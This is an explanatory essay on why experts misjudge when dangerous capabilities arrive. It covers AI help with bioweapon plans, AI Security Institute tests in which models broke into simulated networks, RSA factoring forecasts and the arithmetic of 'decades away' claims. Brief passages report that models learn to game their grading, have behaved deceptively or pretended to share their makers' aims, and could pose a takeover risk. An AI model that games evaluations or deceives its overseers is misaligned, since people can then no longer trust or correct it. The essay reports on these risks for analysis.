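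The trials companies run before a release are smaller and mostly on paper. For its Beam model, Reflection asked novices to write a plan for reconstructing a virus, some with help from Beam and others from a rival model, Kimi K3. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that the result was not statistically significant and that nobody tried the plans in a laboratory. Reflection's own laboratory trials were still at an early stage that November.

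Anthropic has drawn stronger conclusions about its models. In August 2026 it wrote that Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could significantly help a malicious person. It judged that a newer model, Mythos 5.1, could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. But it thought, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

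These judgements may be right, but they do not include a success rate to compare with the 5.2% of 2025. The forecasters, however, did give figures. After learning the first results, they predicted that 7% of people with AI would complete the three tasks in a repeat of the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. They had first expected too much of AI in the laboratory, and now they expected very little change. They may have put too much weight on the models' disappointing results, much as Piet Hut judged the future of computer Go by the weakness of the programs of 1997.

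### Breaking into networks unaided

Forecasts about AI and hacking have looked much less far ahead than the famous forecasts about flight or Go. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre wrote in January 2024 that more advanced uses of AI in cyberattacks were unlikely before 2025. That seems to have been right, since the best models in spring 2024 could barely complete beginners' hacking exercises.

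The NCSC's next forecast, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, called the development of "fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks" unlikely in the period to 2027. It expected that skilled people would still have to take part. British intelligence analysts use "unlikely" to mean a chance of roughly 25 to 35%, so the forecast left a substantial chance of such attacks. It also warned that "technical surprise is likely".

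The main public evidence on what happened next comes from the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests models on simulated company networks. Capturing one of these networks, called The Last Ones, requires 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a person about 20 hours. In April 2026, the institute reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps. It did so in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

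This was an easy target because the model started with access to the network, there was no one defending it, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. The institute concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

More successes followed within months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to take over The Last Ones, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview did so in six of ten attempts. It also took over a simulated industrial control system in three of ten attempts, which no earlier model had done.

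The institute itself underestimated the pace of progress. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of the security tasks that leading models could complete was doubling every eight months, or growing about 2.8-fold a year. Three months later it cut its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, or about 5.9-fold growth a year, for tasks that models completed 80% of the time. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that newer models then exceeded even the faster trend. Extending a measured trend had worked fairly well for computer chess, but here the trend steepened so quickly that dates forecast this way would have been too late.

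The institute also thinks hacking ability is increasingly a by-product of general improvements in programming and in working without supervision. If so, an expert on network attacks could still forecast badly, because the forecast depends mostly on general progress in AI.

In December 2026 the AI Security Institute published results for a harder network, Zero Energy. The institute had reviewed the network's security and had not deliberately left a way in, according to its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded 11 times before an unrelated fault stopped its last attempt, while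 the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

The models again had advantages that a real attacker might lack. The institute had switched off the safeguards meant to stop the public versions from helping with attacks, no security team was watching the network, and a mistake in the setup gave the models a head start. Tests on real software and hardware also show large gains. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Astra solved 39% of the challenges rated hard, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top category.

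Whether the NCSC's forecast failed depends on which attacks it covered. If an attack on an unmonitored test network counts, the event happened 19 months after the forecast, and the squared error for a stated chance of 30% is 0.49. If the forecast covered only attacks by real criminals or states on defended targets, the test does not settle the question, and the squared error will be 0.09 if no such attack occurs by the deadline. The narrower reading fits the document better because its subject was the threat from real attackers. But the statement that skilled people would need to take part already looks doubtful for unmonitored networks.

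OpenAI has a written standard that would make a better forecasting question. Under this standard, a model's hacking ability is "Critical" if the model can, without human help, find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected, critical real-world systems and build working attacks on them. The ability is also "Critical" if the model can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI first said that it could not rule out this level for Astra and later gave both Astra models the rating. The institute said its December results supported that rating.

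Without waiting for a real attack, the NCSC responded to the result by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now, according to Constantin (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

### Present claims and when anyone could score them

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (*'Sock puppets'*, Forbes Australia, 2026). His reason is that training rewards models for getting high scores, which is not the same as helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. Geoffrey Hinton said at the same event that superintelligence was closer than expected and that nobody knew how to keep it under control.

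Christiano's claim has a deadline of November 2029, but it includes no probability or definition of a takeover, so three years without one might be strong evidence against it or almost none. A takeover before the deadline would prove it right. Part of the reasoning is easier to check, because researchers can already test whether models exploit flaws in how they are graded and whether they do so more often as they improve.

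Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan took a different position the same month, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, but they don't assume that this would lead to superintelligence. They think the pace of AI's effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on the technology. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

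The Active Site trial fits their view well, since the models did better on paper than the people using them did in the laboratory. The network tests fit it less well. A hospital has to retrain staff and change its procedures before AI improves its work, but an attacker with a capable model may need few other people. Slow-moving organisations could even increase the danger, because they would also be slow to defend themselves. Kapoor and his co-authors seem to recognise this, since they call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

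Their position accepts fast progress and gives no date by which the effects must be small or large, so it is not a long forecast. It could be scored if they named a measure, such as the difference between AI's results on checkable and open-ended research tasks, and predicted its size in a particular year.

None of these researchers predicts that a specific dangerous capability is decades away. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* comes closest because it is so confident, but its forecast is about machines that can do almost all valuable work. A much less capable model could break into power companies or help someone make a known weapon, so even a correct forecast would not rule out either danger.

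| Claim | Made | When it could be scored | What scorers would still need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully automated advanced cyberattacks unlikely to 2027 | May 2025 | End of 2027 at the latest | A rule for which attacks count |
| With AI, 7% of novices complete the laboratory tasks in 2026, and 11% in 2030 | After the 2025 trial | When someone repeats the trial | A repeat with current models |
| High risk of AI takeover within three years | November 2026 | November 2029 | A probability and a definition of takeover |
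| People and organisations set the pace of AI's effects | November 2026 | No date given | A measure and a date |

The laboratory forecasts would be the easiest to score, because the first trial defined the tasks and the standard for success. But that trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year to set up and run, and by early December 2026 nobody was known to have repeated it.

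## Why do informed people place near things far off?

People who know a field well may place a capability too far in the future because they assume that nobody will find a better method, lack information that others hold, or misjudge how fast results are improving. The wording of the question or the fear of raising a false alarm can also push their answers later. These causes leave different evidence, so it is sometimes possible to tell which one caused the error.

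### The code that would take 40 quadrillion years to break

*A new kind of cipher*, Martin Gardner's August 1977 column for *Scientific American*, introduced readers to RSA, an encryption method that Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman had just invented. The receiver multiplies two large prime numbers and publishes the product. Anyone can use the product to encrypt a message, but decrypting it requires the two primes, and finding them by factoring the product is very slow. Gardner printed a message encrypted with a 129-digit product, now called RSA-129, and the inventors offered $100 to the first person to decrypt it.

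Rivest estimated that factoring a number of 125 or 126 digits, slightly smaller than RSA-129, would take about 40 quadrillion years (4 × 10¹⁶) with the best algorithm known. This was a running time for one method on one machine, and it did not predict when someone might find a better method. But Gardner made a forecast when he described the task as a practical impossibility "in any foreseeable future". In April 1994, less than 17 years later, a team factored RSA-129 with the help of about 600 volunteers, whose computers had worked on it for about seven months.

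Rivest had already allowed for faster computers, so they don't explain why his forecast was wrong. In *The Magic Words Are Squeamish Ossifrage*, their account of the project, Atkins, Graff and colleagues report that he assumed a machine able to multiply two 125-digit numbers and take a remainder in a billionth of a second. Such a machine was still barely imaginable in 1994 and, by their figures, would have been about 360 times as fast as all the project's computers together.

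An arithmetic slip probably explains a small part of the error. In 40 quadrillion years, Rivest's machine would do 1.3 × 10³³ multiplications. The fastest method with a published analysis at the time, Pollard's rho method, needs about 4√*p* multiplications to find a prime *p*, or at most 1.3 × 10³² for a 63-digit prime. Because this is exactly a tenth of Rivest's figure, Atkins and colleagues suspect that he used the rho method and miscounted the zeros. Rivest could not remember how he reached his estimate.

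Better methods explain nearly all the rest. The rho method searches for one of the primes. The quadratic sieve, which the team used in 1994, looks for two squares whose difference is a multiple of the number. *A Tale of Two Sieves* (Pomerance, 1996) gives a small example: 8051 is 90² − 7², so it equals (90 − 7) × (90 + 7), or 83 × 97. Nobody could find such squares for a large number by trying them one at a time, so the sieve collects millions of numbers that are products of small primes, then combines some of them to make a square.

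| Source of the difference | Effect on the running time |
|---|---|
| Probable slip in 1977 | 10 times shorter |
| Better methods | About 2.4 × 10¹⁸ times shorter |
| Real computers instead of Rivest's imaginary one | About 360 times longer |
| All three together | About 6.7 × 10¹⁶ times shorter |

These figures are rough, since Atkins and colleagues call their own comparison of different computers "energetic handwaving". But the methods mattered so much more than anything else that the conclusion still holds. Improvements in hardware also helped make the project practical. Even with the 1994 method, a typical minicomputer of the late 1970s would have needed about 5,000 years for the same work.

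If a forecast was wrong because it held the method fixed, its calculation should still be roughly right for that method. That is true here, because the rho method would still take quadrillions of years on Rivest's machine. It is also true of Bob Myers's calculation for Go, which assumed chess methods, and of Yehoshua Bar-Hillel's argument about translation, which assumed that people would have to write down the machine's knowledge.

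The better approach to factoring combined numbers to make a square, an idea Pomerance traces to the 1920s. But in 1977 mathematicians could not yet calculate accurately how long such a method would take, so it was hard to use in an estimate.

### Knowledge that only a few people have

A much lower estimate was available almost immediately. *A Method for Obtaining Digital Signatures and Public-Key Cryptosystems*, which Rivest, Shamir and Adleman revised in September 1977, gave running times for an unpublished method by Richard Schroeppel. At a million steps a second, it would factor a 100-digit number in 74 years. The formula behind these running times gives about 19,000 years for RSA-129, two trillion times shorter than the figure in the column. The formula leaves out terms that could change the answer a lot, so it gives only a rough idea of the improvement.

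The inventors were also more careful in this paper than the column suggested. They recommended 200-digit numbers to leave a margin for future developments. A German team factored a 200-digit number of this kind in 2005.

If missing information makes forecasts too long, people who have it should expect a shorter wait than people who don't. Schroeppel's method fits this pattern, but forecasts of the Soviet bomb don't, because Americans with more access to secrets tended to give longer estimates. They knew in detail how hard their own programme had been, but much less about what Soviet spies had taken from it.

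Outsiders judging the future of encryption have a similar problem today. Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026) reported in late November that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson was "virtually certain" that Anthropic and OpenAI had made at least one major discovery relevant to code-breaking. Neither company had commented.

The published results are less dramatic. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) describes how an Anthropic researcher used Claude and idle graphics processors to factor a 270-digit number. Newsroom America attributes this record to well-coordinated computing rather than a new algorithm. But methods are improving too. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports two cheaper attacks on an old key size of about 309 digits. Anthropic's *Discovering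 cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports better attacks on two other cryptographic algorithms, though neither affected any system in use.

Kovacs and Ivezic think ordinary computers cannot break the 2048-bit keys now in common use, which have 617 digits. They base that judgement on the methods they know about, as Rivest did.

### Judging by today's failures

Steady exponential progress can look like continual failure. Suppose a job has 100 steps, and a program completes one step in its first annual test, then two, four and eight in the next three. It has gained seven steps in three years, and at that rate the remaining 92 would take another 39 years. If the number keeps doubling, they will take less than four. Someone who checks only whether the program finishes the job will see it fail seven years in a row and then succeed.

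The history of factoring is a real example. According to Pomerance, people could barely factor hard 20-digit numbers in 1970, but 50-digit numbers were becoming routine by 1980. A forecaster in 1980 who expected another three digits a year would have predicted 129 digits in 2006. One who expected the same percentage growth, 2.5-fold every ten years, would have predicted 1990. Factoring reached 129 digits in 1994, so the first forecast would have been twelve years too late and the second four years too early.

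That trend also included changes of method. Programmers switched from another algorithm to the quadratic sieve between 1980 and 1990, so a forecaster could have extended the trend without knowing that the sieve was coming. But in 1976 the number theorist Richard Guy wrote that he would be surprised if anyone regularly factored 80-digit numbers of no special form before the end of the century. By 1990 the record was 116 digits. Guy had allowed at least 24 years for something that took at most about 14, so the waiting-time ratio is at least 1.7.

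This explanation applies only if measurements available at the time already pointed to an earlier date than the forecast. When Garry Kasparov dismissed the idea of a computer beating a grandmaster before 2000, chess programs' ratings had been rising for years and pointed to an earlier date. The explanation can't apply to forecasts of the first solution to a Millennium Prize problem, because there were no earlier solutions from which to project a date.

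### What the question asks for

The surveys of AI researchers provide the best evidence for any of these causes, because the organisers assigned different question wordings at random. In 2023, asking for probabilities instead of years raised the implied wait for machines that outdo people at every task from 17 years to 34.

AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) had already found this effect. Researchers asked when such machines would have a 50% chance of existing gave a median answer of 40 years. Others were asked how likely the machines were within 40 years, and their median answer was 30%, not the 50% that would have been consistent.

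Asking about jobs instead of tasks made an even bigger difference. Grace and colleagues found in 2023 that researchers gave machines an even chance of doing every *task* better than people by 2047, but every *occupation* only by 2116. This is strange, because a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. The answers were more extreme in 2016, when researchers asked for probabilities gave a median chance of 10% that machines would reach this level in all tasks within twenty years, and 0.01% in all occupations.

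Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap. Respondents who were asked about occupations began by considering particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and this may have made them think of more obstacles. Some may also have assumed that employers would have to adopt the machines, although the question told them to ignore this. The researchers also do not know whether asking for a year or for a probability gives more accurate answers.

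People were randomly assigned a wording, so differences in secrecy, incentives or knowledge of the field can't explain these gaps. The change in wording doubled the forecast wait in one comparison and almost quadrupled it in the other. But it probably can't explain the largest errors on its own, such as the forecast for the prize problem, which was about nine times too long.

### The cost of a false alarm

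An expert who warns of a danger that never arrives may look foolish, while one who fails to warn of a real danger can point out that most colleagues missed it too. Suppose a false alarm damages an expert's reputation by *F* and a missed danger damages it by *M*. An expert who cares only about reputation will warn when the probability of the event is above *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*). If a missed danger does a quarter as much damage as a false alarm, that threshold is 80%.

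The public may need a warning at a much lower probability. If being unprepared would do 20 times as much harm as preparing for nothing, the same formula gives a threshold of about 5%. Between 5% and 80%, the expert is better off keeping quiet even though a warning would help the public. An expert could therefore keep quiet without misjudging the probability.

Saying "decades away" can also end an awkward discussion about spending or regulation. Vannevar Bush's advice to leave long-range missiles "out of our thinking" had that effect, whatever his motives. But incentives can just as easily make forecasts too short, for example when a researcher needs funding or a company wants investors.

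If incentives shape forecasts, people with different interests should give different answers, or the same people should answer differently in public and in private. The US Air Force and Navy's rival forecasts of the Soviet bomb fit this pattern. People who volunteered public forecasts of human-level AI gave dates about a decade earlier than those who answered surveys. Publicity therefore seems to encourage earlier dates in that field, which counts against the idea that fear of embarrassment always makes experts too cautious.

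### Tetlock's experts

The American psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the best-known study of how experts' confidence compares with their accuracy. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he scored about 28,000 forecasts by 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. Most questions had three possible outcomes, such as an increase, a decrease, or no change. Overall, the experts did about as well as they would have by giving each outcome an equal chance, and worse than simple statistical rules that extended past trends.

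The experts were also too confident. About 15% of the events they called impossible happened, and about a quarter of those they called certain did not. Specialists did hardly better than well-informed people from other fields. Those who explained everything with one big idea were the least accurate, especially in long-range forecasts about their own subject. When proved wrong, many experts replied that they had almost been right or had only got the timing wrong.

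Some of this carries over to technology. Trend lines have matched or beaten individual forecasters in computer chess and in the 2022 forecasting tournament, and Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener were badly overconfident about the year 2000. The finding about specialists carries over less clearly. AI experts underestimated AI in the 2022 tournament, but by less than the superforecasters did. In the biology laboratory trial, the virologists made the worst forecasts.

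The 15% figure should not be applied to technology, because Tetlock's experts were mostly predicting political and economic events within about ten years. A government that survives this year may still fall the next, whereas technical knowledge usually accumulates, so an invention that people call impossible has more chances to appear as time passes. Calling something impossible is also a different claim from saying it is thirty years away.

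### Explanations after the fact

Critics can fairly object that people choose these explanations after they know the outcome, and that most of them apply equally well to forecasts that predicted things too soon. Léon Dostert also assumed a fixed method when he judged from six rules and 60 chosen sentences that machine translation was a few years away. Feng-hsiung Hsu and his colleagues extended a trend in chess ratings and expected to beat Kasparov about five years earlier than they did. Secrecy led American analysts in the late 1950s to expect far more Soviet long-range missiles than satellite photographs revealed in 1961.

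An explanation that fits errors in both directions can't predict which way the next forecast will be wrong. This objection is weakest against the wording effect, because researchers measured it before anyone knew the outcome. The calculation for RSA-129 shows what went wrong, but RSA-129 is a single case that people remember because the estimate was so wrong. A fair test would be to record in advance which current forecasts assume a fixed method or ignore a measured trend, and then check whether those forecasts are too long more often than others.

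Some inventions may have arrived early for no reason beyond chance. A forecast of a long wait can be sensible even if the invention turns up soon afterward, just as a twenty-sided die can land on 1.

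## How much should a "decades away" claim reassure anyone?

Someone deciding whether to prepare for a dangerous capability needs to know how likely it is to arrive in the next few years. An expert's best guess of "thirty years" doesn't give that probability, even if the guess is a good one, but a little arithmetic can turn it into a rough estimate.

### From thirty years to the next five

Suppose that the capability has the same chance of arriving each year until it arrives, and that the median wait is *T* years. The chance that it still hasn't arrived shrinks by the same factor each year and reaches one half after *T* years, so after *t* years it is 2^(−*t*/*T*). The chance that it has arrived is therefore 1 − 2^(−*t*/*T*). With a median of 30 years, that is about 5% within two years, 11% within five and 21% within ten.

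How reassuring a forecast is depends on how long preparation takes. If a defence takes two years to build, a thirty-year forecast is fairly reassuring. If it takes ten years, there is about a one-in-five chance that the capability will arrive before the defence is ready, even though the forecast is sound.

The chance isn't always the same every year. If a weapon needs a factory that takes ten years to build and nobody has started one, the chance in the next five years is close to zero. The formula is also unnecessary when an expert gives several dates. In 2021 Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, wrote in Cold Takes' *Forecasting transformative AI* that AI that would transform the world had more than a 10% chance of arriving by 2036, about a 50% chance by 2060, and about a two in three chance by 2100. A reader who remembered only "2060" would have missed the 2036 figure, which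 mattered most for the next fifteen years.

All this assumes that the expert understands the problem, but someone may find a better method, as happened with factoring and Go. We can allow for this by putting some weight on a much shorter median, say five years, which means a 50% chance of arrival within five years. With 20% weight on that median and 80% on the expert's thirty years, the chance within five years is 0.8 × 11% + 0.2 × 50%, or about 19%.

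| Expert's median | No doubt | 5% weight on a five-year median | 20% weight | 40% weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 16% | 18% | 23% | 30% |
| 30 years | 11% | 13% | 19% | 27% |
| 100 years | 3% | 6% | 13% | 22% |

The 20% doubt and the five-year median are only illustrations, since past studies give no usable base rate for long forecasts. The table shows that doubt matters most when the forecast is longest. If an expert says 100 years instead of 30, the estimated chance of the technology arriving within five years falls by more than two thirds for listeners with no doubt, but only from 19% to 13% for those with 20% doubt.

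Experts can also be wrong in the other direction, but this doesn't cancel out the effect, because an 11% chance has far more room to rise than to fall. With 20% weight on a five-year median, 20% on a 100-year median and 60% on a thirty-year median, the chance within five years is still 17%.

Experts' understanding of AI has changed quickly. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a well-known model of AI progress had a median date of 2053 for AGI. In 2023 Tom Davidson added the possibility that AI would speed up its own development, and the median moved to 2043. That change raises the chance of AGI within five years from 11% to 16%. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* reports that the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and reversed that opinion two months later.

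### Multiplying many steps

The 2023 paper that gave transformative AI a 0.4% chance of arriving by 2043 instead multiplied the probabilities of ten required steps.

| Step | Probability, if the earlier steps succeed |
|---|---|
| Software able to learn almost any job | 60% |
| Training that takes less time than a person's | 40% |
| Running costs below $25 for each hour of human work replaced | 16% |
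| Good, affordable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Enough chips and electricity | 46% |
| Regulation does not delay arrival past 2043 | 70% |
| Caution prompted by AI itself does not | 90% |
| War does not | 70% |
| A pandemic does not | 90% |
| An economic depression does not | 95% |

Multiplying the paper's probabilities is valid whether or not the steps are independent, because the probabilities are conditional. The chance that A and B both happen always equals the chance of A times the chance of B given A. Critics often object that the steps must be independent, but that applies only to unconditional probabilities. The conditional probabilities are hard to estimate, because by the tenth step the forecaster has to imagine a world in which nine difficult things have already gone well.

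An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that the problem has ten steps and is equally likely to be easy or hard. Each step has a 90% chance of success if the problem is easy and a 30% chance if it is hard. Taken alone, each step has a 60% chance, and multiplying ten of those gives 0.6%. But all ten steps succeed 35% of the time if the problem is easy and almost never if it is hard, so the true chance is about 17%. Each success is evidence that the problem is easy, so a forecaster should give the second step a 75% chance if the first succeeds, and the tenth about 90% if the first nine do.

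Eliezer Yudkowsky described this error in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, using the statistician Nate Silver's forecast about Donald Trump. Silver listed six stages that Trump had to pass to win the 2016 Republican nomination and gave each a 50% chance, for a total chance of under 2%. After Trump had passed four of them, the same method put his chance at 25%, while prediction markets put it at 74%. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), the programmer Jeff Kaufman questioned whether the method tends to mislead. He pointed out that businesses routinely use it to estimate how many people will buy something, and that it works better than guessing the total directly. He was right that one failed forecast proves little. But a business can get conditional probabilities by measuring how many of the people who complete one step go on to the next, and nobody has such data for the steps to transformative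 AI.

Commenters on the paper made more specific objections in the forum discussion *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*. One noted that the estimate for a depression was based on how often depressions had happened in the past, although a world about to automate all work would hardly have a normal economy. The list also included ways that a war could delay AI but none that it could speed AI up. The same commenter thought there was perhaps a 20% chance that an invasion of Taiwan would speed it up.

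The most detailed critic argued that many of the steps were not really requirements, because excellent software can make up for expensive chips, or cheap chips for wasteful software. The critic compared the method to calculating the chance that the sum of five random numbers will be above average by multiplying together each number's 1 in 2 chance of being above its own average, which gives 1 in 32. The right answer is 1 in 2, since a high number can offset a low one.

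One of the paper's two co-authors replied that they had allowed for these connections. Their forecast for chip production would have been far below 46% if they had not assumed that the earlier steps succeeded. They had also considered a wide range of possible computing needs before settling on a single figure. This is an answer to the charge that they simply multiplied unrelated guesses, but it doesn't show that they raised the later probabilities enough.

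None of the steps has been settled, because they all concern nearly all human work and the deadline is 2043. But the 16% for running costs already looks much too low. It depended on an estimate of how much computing a human brain does. The critic pointed out that programs already matched people on many visual tasks while using far less computing than the comparison with brains implied. In the discussion, the co-author conceded that cutting the estimate by a factor of 10 to 100 would raise the step's probability by 10 to 20 percentage points. The fastest break-in to the hardened test network in December 2026 cost about $50. Even the easier network would have taken a person about 20 hours, so the model probably cost less than $2.50 for each hour a person would have needed.

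The 60% for software also looks low after AI's recent results in mathematics and computer security, though neither shows that a program can learn almost any job. The 40% for training is harder to judge. The co-author thought that learning from the real world would be slow because feedback is expensive. Driverless cars, the co-author's example, now carry passengers in many cities, but only after years of driving. On robots, the co-author observed that plenty of people would operate a machine remotely for $1 an hour, yet hardly anyone hires them, which suggests that robot bodies are the obstacle. Nothing in the record since 2023 refutes that argument.

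If the first three steps were certain, the probabilities of the other seven would multiply to about 10%, or 26 times the published figure. Those steps would also become more likely, because software that needs less computing needs fewer chips, and the co-author agreed that an early arrival would leave more time to recover from a war or a depression. One wrong assumption can therefore make several of the estimates too low.

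The 0.4% figure applied only to an extreme standard. In the same discussion, the co-author still expected AI to become vastly more powerful over the next few decades and called its safety an important and neglected problem.

### The cost of preparing too early or too late

The decision to prepare depends on more than the probability that a capability will arrive. In the invented example below, a defence costs $1 billion and takes most of five years to build. If the capability arrives during that time, it does $20 billion of damage to a country that has waited and $10 billion to one that has prepared.

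| | It arrives within five years | It does not | Average cost at a 3% chance | At 11% | At 19% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare now | $11 billion | $1 billion | $1.3 billion | $2.1 billion | $2.9 billion |
| Wait | $20 billion | $0 | $0.6 billion | $2.2 billion | $3.8 billion |

Preparing is worthwhile when the chance that the defence will be needed is higher than its cost divided by the damage it prevents, here 1 ÷ 10, or 10%. If planners take a thirty-year forecast at face value, preparing and waiting are nearly equal choices. With 20% doubt about the expert, preparing is clearly better. If planners had good reason to trust a 100-year forecast, waiting would be better, so long forecasts can be useful to them.

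The result depends heavily on how much damage the capability could do. If it could do $200 billion of damage and the defence still prevented half, preparing would be worthwhile at any chance above 1%, and even a fully trusted 100-year forecast would not justify waiting. This is why people who can't say when AI will become dangerous may still want to prepare. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since* says that the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very fast progress, cannot confidently name a year for AGI but think people should be ready for it to come soon.

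The table leaves out an important option, which is to wait for a warning before preparing. This is often the cheapest choice if the warning comes early enough.

### Commitments that need no date

Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) describes commitments to have certain protections in place if an AI model has a certain capability. People who disagree about when AI will reach that capability can accept the same commitment. Those who think it is thirty years away should expect the commitment to require little of them until then.

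Transformer's *What would evidence-based AI policy* gives one of Karnofsky's examples, in which the trigger is a model that could replace an expert adviser on making chemical or biological weapons. A company could then release the model only if even a determined user would reliably fail to get that advice, and would have to store it so securely that terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain a copy.

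Anthropic published the first company policy of this kind in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. In December 2024, the Carnegie Endowment counted only three relatively detailed policies, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, although 16 companies had promised to write one. Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that one aim was to make companies work urgently on protections, since a company without them would have to hold back its own models.

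These policies depend on someone noticing that a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic (2026) rewrote its policy in February of that year, after using it for more than two years. The company had hoped that preset thresholds would give the whole industry a clear signal to act, but it found a "zone of ambiguity" around them, according to AiNews' *Anthropic Revises AI Safety Policy with Risk Reports, External Review*. A model can come so close to a threshold that tests can't show whether the model has crossed it.

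Tests also take time, and models improve while people run them. Suppose a thorough test takes six months and building the protections takes another twelve. A company that waits for proof of the dangerous ability itself would then have its protections ready a year and a half late. The AI Security Institute estimated in early 2026 that the length of the hacking tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, models could complete tasks about 14 times as long by the time the protections were ready, so the trigger would have to be a task about one fourteenth as long as the one people are worried about.

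A low trigger makes false alarms more likely, and companies may then be tempted to move it. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* argues that something like this has already happened informally. In 2020, someone might have promised to pause AI development if a model behaved deceptively or pretended to share its makers' aims. Models have since done such things, and development has continued. Nobody had made such a promise, and the author chose the triggers knowing what had happened, but the example is still a fair warning that results that would once have seemed alarming can come to seem normal.

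Writing the trigger down helps only if the company can't easily rewrite it. GovAI worries that other companies will use Anthropic's revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, though it prefers an honest revision to a promise a company won't keep. Laws are harder to change, and AiNews reports that Anthropic sees the principles behind these policies in newer rules in California, New York and the European Union. But those rules mostly require companies to publish how they assess and reduce risks, rather than to stop.

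### Could the same argument justify any alarm?

Critics can object that this reasoning would make people afraid of anything they can imagine. For example, experts also say that antigravity is very far off, if it is possible at all. Putting 20% weight on a five-year median would give it at least a 10% chance of arriving within five years, which is absurd.

An estimate of the chance that a technology will arrive earlier than forecast has to rest on evidence about that technology. There is no device that produces a little antigravity, no measured trend towards more of it, and no large industry trying to build it, so the chance of its early arrival should be close to zero. AI models already break into test networks, and researchers can measure how quickly they are improving, so it makes sense to doubt a long forecast about hacking much more than one about antigravity. There is no agreed way to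 turn such evidence into a probability, though, and someone who wants to raise an alarm can always choose a high one.

*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes the reverse of multiplying steps, which is making an event look likely by listing many separate routes to it. Ten independent routes with a 5% chance each give a 40% chance that at least one succeeds. But if all ten depend on the same unsolved problem, the chance could be as low as 5%. People who warn about AI by listing many possible disasters need to check whether the disasters share such a dependency, and people who list many obstacles need to check whether the obstacles would be overcome together.

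Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, compared the debate about AI destroying humanity to "worrying about turbojet safety in 1920." *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty (linkpost TIME)* replies that another breakthrough could bring AGI within months, so rules need to be in place beforehand. LeCun has a point about detailed rules, since the first jet aircraft flew in 1939 and nobody in 1920 could have written useful standards for its engine. The comparison works less well for abilities that testers can already examine, for example by giving a model a network to attack and seeing how far it gets.

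Precautions also do harm. Filters that block dangerous biology questions can hinder legitimate researchers, and a pause delays useful medicines along with dangerous knowledge. Acting on a short forecast can also be a mistake. Hospitals would have been wrong to take Geoffrey Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists. These risks are a good reason to start with measures that are cheap, easy to reverse or useful anyway. Fixing security flaws protects a hospital from human criminals even if AI attacks never become common, and watching for new outbreaks helps against natural diseases. A long pause in research needs much stronger evidence to justify it.

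An expert's "decades" can be unreliable without the danger being near. In 1983, a forecast that laser defence against nuclear missiles was decades away would have been right, however badly experts had done on other weapons. If a forecast is worthless, people should fall back on what they would have believed without it, which for most imagined technologies is still a long wait. But where the damage would be great and the defence slow to build, the danger doesn't have to be near to justify preparing, and in the example above a one-in-ten chance was enough.
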